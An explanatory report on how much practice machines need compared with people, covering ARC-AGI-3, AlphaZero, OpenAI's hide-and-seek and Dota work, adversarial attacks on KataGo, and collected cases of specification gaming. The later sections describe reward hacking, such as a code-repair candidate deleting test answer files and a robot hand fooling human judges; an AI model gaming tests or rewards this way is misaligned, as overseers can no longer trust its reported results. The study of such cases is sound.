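DDQN and the reasoning models both received a tidy description of the board, but conventional learners often have to work from the picture on the screen, as people do. In *PlayTrain*, Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to play eight arcade-style games for 100 seconds each, with instructions only about the controls. They then trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and IMPALA, on images from the same games.

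On six of the eight games, at least one of the algorithms reached the people's average score. Truong and colleagues report how many steps this took for two of those games, 1 million for Flappy Bird and 81 million for CoinRun. Neither algorithm matched people at Caveflyer or VVVVVV, a platform game in which the player flips gravity.

If the games ran at the usual 60 frames a second, 100 seconds of play is 6,000 steps, so the machine needed about 170 times as much experience as a person for Flappy Bird and 13,500 times as much for CoinRun. A person would need more than 15 days of continuous play to play 81 million steps. The machine would need about four minutes at the average training speed that Truong and colleagues report for IMPALA with the same kind of network, about 350,000 steps a second.

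These ratios depend heavily on the algorithm. Only PPO learned Flappy Bird, and only IMPALA caught up with people at CoinRun. Truong and colleagues used the same settings for every game, and tuning them might have reduced the number of steps. But tuning also uses experience. Botos and colleagues tried 256 combinations of settings for DDQN on each game, and the step counts in the table cover only the runs with the best combination.

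The human target that some algorithms took millions of steps to reach was also fairly low. It was the average score over a person's first 100 seconds, including beginner's mistakes, and people would presumably have done better with an hour's practice.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores learning

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, built a benchmark to measure this kind of efficiency directly. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of puzzle games, each with at least six levels, played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the goal or the rules. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they assume only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and goal-directed behaviour. The first level is easy, but the designers checked that random play could not win the later ones within a million steps.

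For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions the median successful person needed by the number the machine used, then squares the result. A machine that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25% of the credit, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Under this rule, exploration helps only if it soon saves more actions than it uses, a trade-off that *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) analyses formally. Only actions in the game count, so a model loses no credit for reasoning at length between moves.

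When ARC Prize released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%, although people could solve every game. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game.

The harnesses differ mostly in memory. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write between moves. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and compresses long histories so the model can still use them. OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that these two features tripled its scores in July with GPT-5.6 Sol.

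Memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, far above its best result in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and also warns against the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in that harness.

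The standard harness is better for comparing models with each other because it gives them all the same interface. The Provider Adapter is arguably better for comparing a model with people, since people can remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* reports results from both.

In the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected a gap between people and machines to remain on this measure even after machines could solve the games. Its baseline came from about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles, so experts might still do better than Astra. The Astra run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for the whole set of games, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game they attempted, before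 bonuses.

### Better learners or better prepared?

People may learn new games faster than DDQN because they learn in a better way, or because they already know most of what they need. Researchers disagree about how much each matters, and the answer affects how to interpret sample-efficiency figures.

One explanation for why people learn games faster than machines is the experience an adult brings to a first game. At 60 steps a second, 25 years of waking life comes to about 30 billion steps, nearly 400 times what IMPALA needed for CoinRun. Hardly any of that time was spent on anything like CoinRun, but it taught the person that things fall and that keys open doors. Evolution supplied further preparation, which nobody knows how to count in steps.

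People can use this preparation before they have played a game. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, asked 238 people to read the rules of unfamiliar board games and judge who was likely to win. Where the researchers could calculate the correct answers, people's judgments accounted for 62% of the variation in those answers. A simple model that simulates about six quick games, looking only one move ahead in each, matched the judgments well. However, the games were variations on games like noughts and crosses, so most participants would have had some idea of what to look for.

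Part of the evidence that people have a better way of learning comes from machines that copy it. *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) tested people and machines on ten games of the same type as Bait and Chase, counting lives instead of steps. People learning without advice typically solved nine of the ten games within 10 lives. DDQN didn't complete a single level within that limit. Another program solved all ten games. It writes candidate rules as short programs, checks them against what happens in the game, and plans its moves using the best candidate.

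This program had some preparation too, because its designers gave it a list of the kinds of rules a game could have. But even with only five objects on the screen, the list allows more than 10²⁰ sets of rules. The program had to find a good set in a handful of lives, so much of its success must come from how it learns.

The reasoning models provide a cleaner test, because researchers can switch off a trained network's written reasoning without removing its knowledge. When Botos and colleagues did this with DeepSeek V3.2, the share of levels it won fell from 65% to 18%. Knowledge also did little to help LLaMA 3.1, an older language model that Colas and colleagues tested. It never solved more than one level of any game, even though they prompted it to reason step by step.

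Neither explanation is enough on its own. Dubey and colleagues showed that people become much slower when they can't use what they know, and the DeepSeek result shows that a machine can have a great deal of knowledge and still play badly. Most of the human advantage over DDQN probably comes from having useful expectations and being able to reason with them. The studies can't measure each contribution more precisely, because every adult brings past experience to the game.

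Sample efficiency therefore measures learning from a particular starting point. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 65 steps don't include its training on text or its earlier reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and code, just as people's 73 steps don't include what they learned in childhood. A model may also have been trained on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could generate millions of them for training, and suggests that this happened, by accident or design, with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for ARC puzzles although the prompt had not mentioned it. This is a reason for caution about how new the ARC-AGI-3 games were to Astra, although it doesn't show that Astra had been trained for them.

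Prior knowledge can also make people miss things. In one of the games that Colas and colleagues used, a player who read a false warning that green blocks were dangerous avoided them for the first three attempts, while other players touched them about five times over those attempts. In another game, which requires trying combinations of objects, 40% of people completed fewer than two of the four levels. About a quarter tested the combinations systematically and did as well as the rule-writing program.

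A reinforcement learner that starts from nothing has no such expectations. It wastes many attempts on actions that a person would dismiss, but occasionally one of them works. This may partly explain why such systems find solutions that surprise people, although these studies did not measure surprise.

### What a keyboard leaves out

Games like these are a poor guide to how quickly people and machines learn physical skills. ARC-AGI-3 leaves out physical skill on purpose, and nothing in its games changes until the player acts, so the player has time to think between moves. In *Reason to Play*, too, the game advanced one step for each reply from a reasoning model. A robot that is losing its balance can't stop to write out its reasoning or undo its last move.

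Pressing a key in these games also sends the same command every time. A robot's motors behave differently as they heat up, wear out or carry a heavier load, and its sensors are noisy. Part of learning a physical skill is learning to cope with this variation, which a machine that works out the rules of Bait in 48 steps has not had to do.

Even in keyboard games, some skills seem hard to teach in words. Colas and colleagues gave some players written advice from earlier players, and the median number of attempts needed fell from 4 to 2.25. But the advice helped least in games that need quick reactions and precise control, such as Aliens and Missile Command. If words can't replace practice even when players move only their fingers, the reasoning models' main strength may help less in table tennis or walking.

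People can learn Bait in a minute but need years to play table tennis like a professional, so the gap between people and conventional reinforcement learners could be smaller for physical skills like this than for puzzles. A fair test would give both learners the same unfamiliar controls and count all their practice from the start. Swift's races against human champions didn't do this, because they compared finished skill and the pilots had already flown for years.

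## Training records from board games and simulated worlds

Developers' records of full training runs cover a machine's practice from its first attempt. Races between already trained players don't show how much practice those players needed. The records don't include a human beginner learning alongside the machine, but they give the number of attempts, the hours and the hardware, and some show when each new strategy appeared.

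### Forty-four million games of chess

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaZero. The program started with random moves and no example games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Before each move in training, AlphaZero used the network to look ahead along 800 lines of play, and tended to choose the move it had examined most often. After each game, the training process adjusted the network's outputs towards the moves the search had favoured and the actual result, so later searches started from better guesses.

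The chess run lasted nine hours. About 5,000 of Google's specialised chips played the games, and 64 newer ones updated the network. After four hours, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, when both had one second per move. The finished program then played 100 slower games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest. DeepMind trained separate copies for Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The last column of the table shows how long a person would take to play the same number of games at ten a day.

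| Game | Games played | Training time | Program it overtook, and when | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish, after 4 hours | 12,000 years |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo, in under 2 hours | 6,600 years |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Lee, after 8 hours | 5,700 years |

If the machines produced games at a steady rate, AlphaZero had played about 19 million games when it overtook Stockfish. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 5,000 years to play that many. In sixty years, that person would play 219,000 games, which AlphaZero's machines finished in less than three minutes.

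AlphaZero trained quickly because its games were short and many copies played at once. It spent about 40 milliseconds on each move, so a game of 80 moves took roughly three seconds. To finish 44 million games in nine hours, it had to play more than 4,000 at once, or nearly one per chip. A single chip would have needed about five years to play them all.

People already knew much of what AlphaZero found. Silver and colleagues looked at the 12 most popular human openings, each recorded more than 100,000 times in an online database. AlphaZero discovered all of them on its own and played them often during training.

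### Move 37

On 10 March 2016, DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo played the second of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) reports that several of AlphaGo's moves in that game surprised the expert commentators. The most famous was the 37th move of the game. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo, writes on Google Arts & Culture that no experienced player would have chosen it, and that AlphaGo calculated the chance of a player doing so as one in ten thousand.

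That figure estimates how likely a person was to play the move, not how likely AlphaGo was. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo first learned from thousands of expert games, then played against versions of itself. The expert games taught it which moves people tend to choose, and its search used those probabilities to guide where it looked. A separate network predicted the winner. Bailey explains in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that AlphaGo must have predicted very good results from the move to make up for such a low starting probability.

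AlphaGo had started from human games, and without them it could not have estimated how strange the move would look to a person. Fan Hui is therefore only partly right to credit the move to AlphaGo's freedom from human tradition. AlphaGo's advantage was that it could keep examining a move that people would have dismissed.

The rare-solution formula gives a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 players in the same position would try the move. That player would still have to find out that it was good, and the result of a single game is poor evidence. AlphaGo could play out many continuations before choosing a move, so it was better placed both to find a good move and to identify it as good.

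AlphaGo won the match 4–1. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that experts had expected programs to need at least ten more years to reach this level.

### Hide-and-seek

The designers of a simulated physical world may not know everything that is possible in it. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which simulated players learned hide-and-seek. Each game had one to three hiders and one to three seekers, in a space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Players could move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. A game lasted 240 steps. The seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

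After that, the hiders scored 1 point at each step if they were all out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite score. Any player who strayed too far outside the play area lost 10 points. Players got no points directly for using boxes or ramps, so they had a reason to use them only if it helped them hide or seek.

At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games the hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to push a ramp up to the shelter and jump in. The hiders needed only 10 million more to learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before the seekers could move.

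Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last strategy. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before they built anything.

This "box surfing" was possible because players in the simulation moved by applying a force to their own bodies, and could do so even when they weren't touching the ground. If a seeker standing on a box gripped it and pushed itself forward, the box moved too. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* describes strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

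Box surfing is hard to classify as reward hacking, because the seekers did find the hiders. But it works only in this simulator. A real robot cannot move a box by standing on it and pushing itself forward, so a policy that relied on it would fail on physical hardware. Baker and colleagues list box surfing among several ways the players exploited small inaccuracies in the simulation.

The timing also shows that inspecting a system during training can mislead. With the default settings, the players took 34 hours and 132 million games to reach the ramp defence. At that rate, 380 million games take about four days, more than two and a half of which fall between the ramp defence and box surfing. An engineer who checked during that time could easily have concluded, as the designers had, that the players had run out of new strategies.

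The results depended on how much the starting layout varied as well as on the number of games. When Baker and colleagues varied the layout less, fewer of the strategies appeared, and some were cruder. For instance, hiders might run away and carry a box as a shield.

### Why more copies eventually stop helping

OpenAI Five learned to play the video game Dota 2 by playing many games in parallel. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. According to OpenAI, it had practised for about 45,000 years of game time by the end of its training, at an average of 250 years a day.

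Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that they ran the practice games at about half the speed of a human game because this let them run slightly more than twice as many at once. In the formula for practice time, s was therefore a half, so k had to be about 180,000 to fit in 250 years of play a day.

Adding copies shortens training only up to a point, because the program learns in a series of updates. At each update, it uses a batch of recent experience to estimate which small change to the network would raise the reward. The estimate is like an opinion poll. Polling a thousand people is much more accurate than polling ten, but polling two million gives almost the same answer as polling one million. Once the estimate is accurate, extra experience barely improves the update.

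McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, put this into a formula:

progress per update = greatest possible progress / (1 + C / B)

B is the number of steps in the batch. C is the noise scale, which measures how much estimates of the right change vary between individual pieces of experience. It is roughly the variance of those estimates divided by the squared size of their average. If the estimates vary widely and their average is small, C is large and a big batch is worth using.

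Suppose that C is 1,000 and that a task would take 100 updates if every update were perfect. The formula then gives these figures:

| Steps in each batch | Progress per update, compared with the maximum | Updates needed | Total steps of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 1,100 | 110,000 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 200 | 200,000 |
| 10,000 | 91% | 110 | 1.1 million |
| 100,000 | 99% | 101 | 10.1 million |

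If each update takes the same time, going from 100 steps per batch to 1,000 makes training more than five times as fast and uses less than twice as much experience. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 only cuts the number of updates from 110 to 101, and it uses nine times as much experience. The turning point is called the critical batch size. At that size, training needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum experience. In this example it is 1,000 steps, equal to the noise scale.

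McCandlish and colleagues made several simplifications to derive the formula, then tested it on tasks ranging from image recognition to games. The noise scale generally predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten. Critical batch sizes ranged from 20 for a simple image task to apparently more than 10 million for Dota 2, although the full set of Dota runs needed to check this was too expensive. The critical size also tends to grow at least tenfold during training, because a skilled player's remaining mistakes are subtler than a beginner's and take more data to detect.

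If the critical batch size for Dota 2 really was above 10 million, doubling the batches that Berner and colleagues used should have nearly halved the training time. In their own test, increasing the batch eightfold, from 123,000 steps to 983,000, made training only about 2.5 times as fast, so reaching a given level took about three times as much experience. By the formula, this matches a noise scale of roughly 270,000 steps. The test covered only early training, when the noise scale is smaller, and Berner and colleagues did not adjust the other settings to suit each batch size. They think large batches may help more later on.

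The bigger batch still saved time. Berner and colleagues used it to train a fresh copy of the system to a superhuman level in two months, and they estimate that the smaller batch would have taken at least five. In hide-and-seek, halving the default batch hardly changed the number of games the players needed to learn the ramp defence, but with a quarter of the default they never learned it.

Data from parallel practice also has to be recent. In an early version of OpenAI Five, each machine finished a whole game before sending its data, which could be several hours old by the time the program learned from it. Updates based on this data were often useless or even harmful, because they corrected the mistakes of a policy that had since changed. Even a delay of a few minutes slowed learning significantly. Using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight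 times could prevent the system from learning to play competently. The machines eventually sent data after about every 30 seconds of play.

### What the developers supplied

All of these figures come from the organisations that built the systems. DeepMind chose Stockfish's version and settings for the match, and OpenAI set the conditions under which OpenAI Five met human players. OpenAI Five could use only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written rules decided which items to buy. It also received all the available information at once, whereas people have to click around the map to see it. Its reaction time was less of an advantage, averaging 217 milliseconds compared with about 250 for a typical person.

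A training time also leaves out most of the developers' work. OpenAI Five's run lasted ten months, during which the team changed the system more than twenty times as the game and their ideas changed. The fresh copy, which used the finished design from the start, needed only about a fifth of the computing and won over 98% of its games against the original. Its two months of training are a fair measure of how long the machine took to learn, but they exclude the time people spent developing that design. AlphaZero's nine hours likewise exclude the work on AlphaGo and its successors, from which it inherited many of its settings.

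The tasks were unusually convenient. AlphaZero used its perfect knowledge of the rules to work out the exact position that would follow each move it considered. The rules also determined who had won. Because AlphaZero's reward was the result of the game, training records from chess provide little evidence about reward hacking.

Repeating a game or a simulated robot's fall also costs very little, unlike repeating a physical robot's fall. But a system can exploit a small error in the simulator, as happened in hide-and-seek.

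### What people learned from the machines

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero's network. They used positions illustrating each concept to teach four top grandmasters, all of whom got better at solving such positions. This suggests that people can learn at least some of what AlphaZero found in millions of games without repeating that practice. However, four players are too few to measure the size of the benefit, and a better score on selected positions may not lead to more wins.

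*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) examines more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a superhuman Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's preferred move. Professionals made significantly better decisions once such programs existed. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

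This is consistent with the idea that programs like AlphaGo encouraged players to break with tradition, but it doesn't prove it, because other things also changed in professional Go over those years. The measure also has a weakness, because a player who memorises a program's favourite moves will score well when a similar program rates their play, even if they don't understand the moves. Still, a human expert can apparently pick up a good idea with far less trial and error than a machine needs to find it, which makes some unanticipated solutions useful to people.

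### Positions that practice never reached

A program can play millions of games against itself and still be unprepared for an opponent who plays differently. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained a new program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program's main strategy is to get KataGo to build a closed loop of stones, then surround and capture it. This works even when KataGo examines up to 10 million positions before each move. One of the researchers, an experienced Go player, learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

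KataGo's developer added examples of such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65% of its games against a December 2023 version of KataGo. After KataGo had further defensive training, another attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even though KataGo was examining about 65,000 positions per move. Both attackers used variations on the loop that a person could easily handle. These win rates were lower than the original attack's against an undefended KataGo, so the training probably made the weakness harder to exploit without removing it.

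A likely explanation is that self-play covers the positions that strong copies of the same program tend to reach. If no copy tries the loop, no copy has to learn how to answer it. AlphaZero's performance on chess puzzles supports this. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI System Beats Chess Puzzles With ‘Artificial Brainstorming’*, researchers gave AlphaZero 53 puzzles in the style of the mathematician Roger Penrose, with contrived positions that rarely occur in normal play. It solved fewer than 4% of them at first, and 96% after the researchers trained it on games that started from those positions. The method could therefore learn the puzzles, but ordinary self-play had not provided the necessary practice.

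The same researchers then combined up to ten versions of AlphaZero with different training and styles of play. The combined system solved more than half of the Penrose puzzles and beat the original AlphaZero in most matches. More varied practice seems to have helped, although additional practice of the same kind had not.

OpenAI Five faced a wider range of opponents when OpenAI opened it to the public for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games and lost the other 42 to 29 different teams. People had abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, but its win rate without those games is still about 99%. An average like this measures performance against the usual range of opponents, so it is a poor guide to performance against someone who has found a weakness and can use it every time.

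### Learning rules discovered by machine

In all of these systems, people wrote the update rule, which determines how the policy changes in response to experience. Machines can also search for that rule. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a system with two levels of learning. At the lower level, a population of learners practised various tasks under the current rule. At the upper level, a program repeatedly adjusted the rule so that the learners would improve more.

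The resulting rule replaced value functions, the estimates of future reward that many human-designed algorithms rely on, with an alternative learned during training. Oh and colleagues had trained the rule only on toy problems and were surprised that it also worked reasonably well on Atari games.

Another team published a much stronger version, called DiscoRL, in Nature in 2025. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) describes DiscoRL's released rule as able to match or surpass human-designed ones on Atari games and two other sets of game-like tasks, Procgen and Crafter. Most of these tests involved a single learner. In a cooperative game, each change in one player's policy also changes what its teammate experiences, so a rule that works well for a single learner may not work well there.

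Finding these rules took a great deal of practice. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), one of them required about 600 million steps on each of 57 Atari games, or 34.2 billion steps in total, which is 18 years of continuous play at 60 steps a second. A new learner that uses the rule starts with an untrained network, so its step count doesn't include the practice used to find the rule.

The search improved the rule through a long series of small changes, within a range of possible rules that the researchers had defined. It could not produce a completely different approach to learning, and people still chose the tasks and the rewards. But using a rule found this way makes the learning process harder to inspect. Anyone can read the bucket-throwing arm's rule and work out why the arm got stuck on medium throws, whereas DiscoRL's rule is a neural network, so engineers may have to run it to learn how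 it will respond to a strange reward.

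## Collected reports of unexpected solutions

Two collections gather short accounts of surprises from many systems. They can show whether surprises like the box surfing in hide-and-seek turn up elsewhere, which the training record of a single system can't. They are more useful for learning what designers overlook than how often they overlook it.

### Who gathered the accounts

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects stories from researchers who work on digital evolution. In this form of trial and error, a program keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one, and fills the next generation mostly with altered copies of the high scorers. The score serves the same purpose as the reward in reinforcement learning, but the alterations are random.

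The organisers sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 stories. The stories are first-hand accounts by researchers who became co-authors. Lehman and colleagues call the collection fact-checked, although only the researchers can say whether a result surprised them.

Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind started the other collection, a list of examples of specification gaming (reward hacking) in digital evolution and reinforcement learning. She explains in *Specification gaming examples in AI* that she combined several existing lists and included only behaviours that were "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Anyone can submit a case through an online form. Most entries are therefore second-hand, and checking one means going back to the original report.

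The list has no fixed size. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, put it at around 60 examples. A copy of *Specification Gaming Examples* that was online by April 2024 has 74 lines including headings, which suggests about 70 examples. Some of these are also among the 32 stories, so the two counts can't simply be added.

Lehman and colleagues group their stories partly by how the researchers felt about the result, with one group for solutions that exceeded expectations. Grouping them by what the designers overlooked gives four causes: another way to earn the reward, a flaw in the simulator, a flaw in the measurement, and a real physical effect the designers had not considered.

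### Mistakes in the reward, the simulator and the measurement

The best-known example of a learner earning its reward in an unintended way comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learner trained on the game's score. Players are supposed to finish the race ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The learner found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing its turns to hit them as they came back. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the learner scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

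The game counted the targets correctly, but hitting targets was a poor substitute for racing, because a boat can keep earning points by circling and stops earning them once it finishes the course. Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward for partial progress. In this game, a boat could earn more points from partial progress than from finishing.

When a simulator has a flaw, the computer miscalculates what happened. In one of the stories Lehman and colleagues published, Robert Feldt used digital evolution in 1997 to design a controller for stopping aircraft on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the controller sets how hard to brake them. A good controller stops the aircraft without putting too much stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot.

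Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. They braked with enormous force, which the simulator stored as a number with a maximum size. Anything above the maximum rolled over to zero, as an old car's mileage counter does after its highest reading, so the simulator sometimes recorded no force and therefore no stress. On a real carrier, the same controller could have torn the aircraft apart.

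Feldt's search found this solution in very few attempts. The simulator's error was so easy to exploit that p, in the formula for rare solutions, was evidently not small.

A measurement can also be wrong when the simulator is accurate. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The reward came from people who judged its attempts from a camera view. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which can look much like grasping in a flat picture, so people approved of attempts in which it held nothing.

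The judges had the right goal but were misled about whether the hand had achieved it, whereas the CoastRunners score was an accurate count of the wrong thing. An automated test can also wrongly report success. In another of Lehman and colleagues' stories, a program evolved repairs for faulty code and scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. With nothing left to compare, the test gave every candidate in that generation a perfect score.

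### A circuit evolved on a real chip

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit without a simulator, directly on a chip whose wiring a computer could change. The chip had a grid of small cells, each connected to its four neighbours, and Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of it. A string of 1,800 ones and zeros set what each cell did and where it sent its signals.

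The circuit had to tell two tones apart, one of 1,000 cycles a second and one of 10,000, and hold its output at 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. Thompson provided no components outside the chip and no clock to time the cycles, which would have made the task easy. A signal crosses a cell in less than five billionths of a second, while even the faster tone takes a ten-thousandth of a second per cycle. The cells had to measure a period at least 20,000 times longer than their own delay, and many people thought this was impossible.

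Thompson started with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order, and scored how much the chip's average output differed between the tones. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and made the other 49 by combining and randomly altering higher-scoring strings.

The best of the first 50 circuits put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500, the output looked right on an oscilloscope, which displays voltage over time, and the last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped the search after 5,000 generations.

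This worked only because the score rewarded small improvements. Earlier attempts failed when the score measured only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a digital 1 from a 0. This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic on rewards for partial progress.

The search was slow. Testing 50 circuits in each of 5,000 generations takes 250,000 tests, or about 14.5 days at five seconds each, which agrees with Thompson's report of two to three weeks. In the formula for practice time, k and s were both 1. A single machine working in real time can therefore find a strange solution if it runs for long enough.

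### What the circuit used

Engineers normally treat each cell of such a chip as a logic gate that outputs either 0 or 1, but a cell is a group of transistors whose voltage passes through every value in between. Digital designers follow rules that keep these intermediate voltages from mattering, such as using a clock to coordinate the parts. The evolved circuit followed no such rules and had many loops in which a cell's output fed back into its own input, with nothing to coordinate them.

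To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held their outputs constant and checked whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output, yet holding them constant made the circuit perform worse. One cell's output was not connected to anything, but holding it constant badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic fields.

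An engineer would have excluded such effects because nobody can design with them on paper. According to Thompson, that would require equations for how every piece of metal and silicon in the circuit interacts. To keep the job manageable, designers divide a circuit into parts and limit how the parts affect one another. The search required only measurements of how well the circuit worked, not an understanding of it, so these limits were unnecessary.

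However, the score did not distinguish lasting properties of the chip from incidental conditions in the laboratory. During evolution, the chip's temperature stayed within about five degrees of 31°C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for the faster tone began to drop out for a small part of the time. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows on a breezy evening, the slower tone caused similar errors.

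He also loaded the final population onto a different corner of the same chip. The score of the previously best circuit fell by about 7%, but another circuit came within 0.1% of a perfect score. Another 100 generations, or about seven hours of testing, restored perfect performance.

Lehman and colleagues write that Thompson's circuit worked only in the temperature conditions of the laboratory, but Thompson measured a ten-degree working range, outside which the circuit got worse gradually. The story seems to have become more extreme in the retelling, even in a collection that aimed to check its facts.

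### The oscillator that picked up radio signals

Paul Layzell later tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. He used a board with ten transistors and a grid of switches that a computer could set to connect them in different ways (Bird and Layzell, 2002, *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*). The circuit was meant to oscillate at 25,000 cycles a second without the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the timing.

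Ten transistors connected at random are extremely unlikely to oscillate. In early trials, Layzell rewarded only oscillation, so the search had no partial successes to improve on. To get the search started, he added a reward for any strong output signal, even noise.

Ten of the 20 runs produced a real oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but when the researchers examined them with an oscilloscope, they found weak signals whose frequency kept changing. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory rather than oscillating. The radio signals happened to stay steady enough during each two-millisecond measurement for the circuits to score well.

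A radio needs an aerial, and nobody had provided one, so the circuits used the metal tracks printed on the board as an aerial, connected to an open switch with a very high electrical resistance. Many of the circuits that failed to oscillate were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when someone's hand came near.

More than one of the four causes contributed to the radio. The reward for signal strength gave the search another way to score, and the measurement was too short to show that the frequency was drifting. Neither mistake would have produced a radio if the board had been unable to pick up signals from the room, a physical effect that Layzell had not accounted for.

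Other circuits in Layzell's experiments depended on equally odd things:

- In earlier experiments, some circuits used the oscilloscope that was measuring them as part of their wiring, and stopped working when someone unplugged it.
- Some of the real oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench from the mains. They worked again after the computer reset the switches, with the iron on or off, but only if it set the switches in the original order.
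- Replacing the transistors with supposedly identical ones changed the output frequency by up to 30%.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not realistically have produced the radio. A programmer has to decide in advance which outside influences a simulated circuit can respond to, and nobody would have thought to include the computers across the room. Even when the researchers simulated one of the real oscillators, including all the stray electrical effects they expected, it didn't oscillate. Only a search on real equipment can exploit physical effects that a simulator leaves out, although a search in a simulator can exploit the simulator's errors, as Feldt's did.

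Solutions found on real equipment can be robust. Lehman and colleagues report that Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small two-wheeled robots that had to reach a light. The textbook solution is to steer towards the light with slight turns from side to side, but many of the robots spun towards it in seemingly wasteful loops. Spinning still worked at higher motor speeds, was less affected by differences between robots, and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner.

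Watson and Ficici also worked out why the search kept finding the spinning solution. A very wide range of controller settings produces spinning, while few settings provide the delicate balance that the textbook solution needs, so random changes are much more likely to reach spinning first.

### Why the collections give no rates

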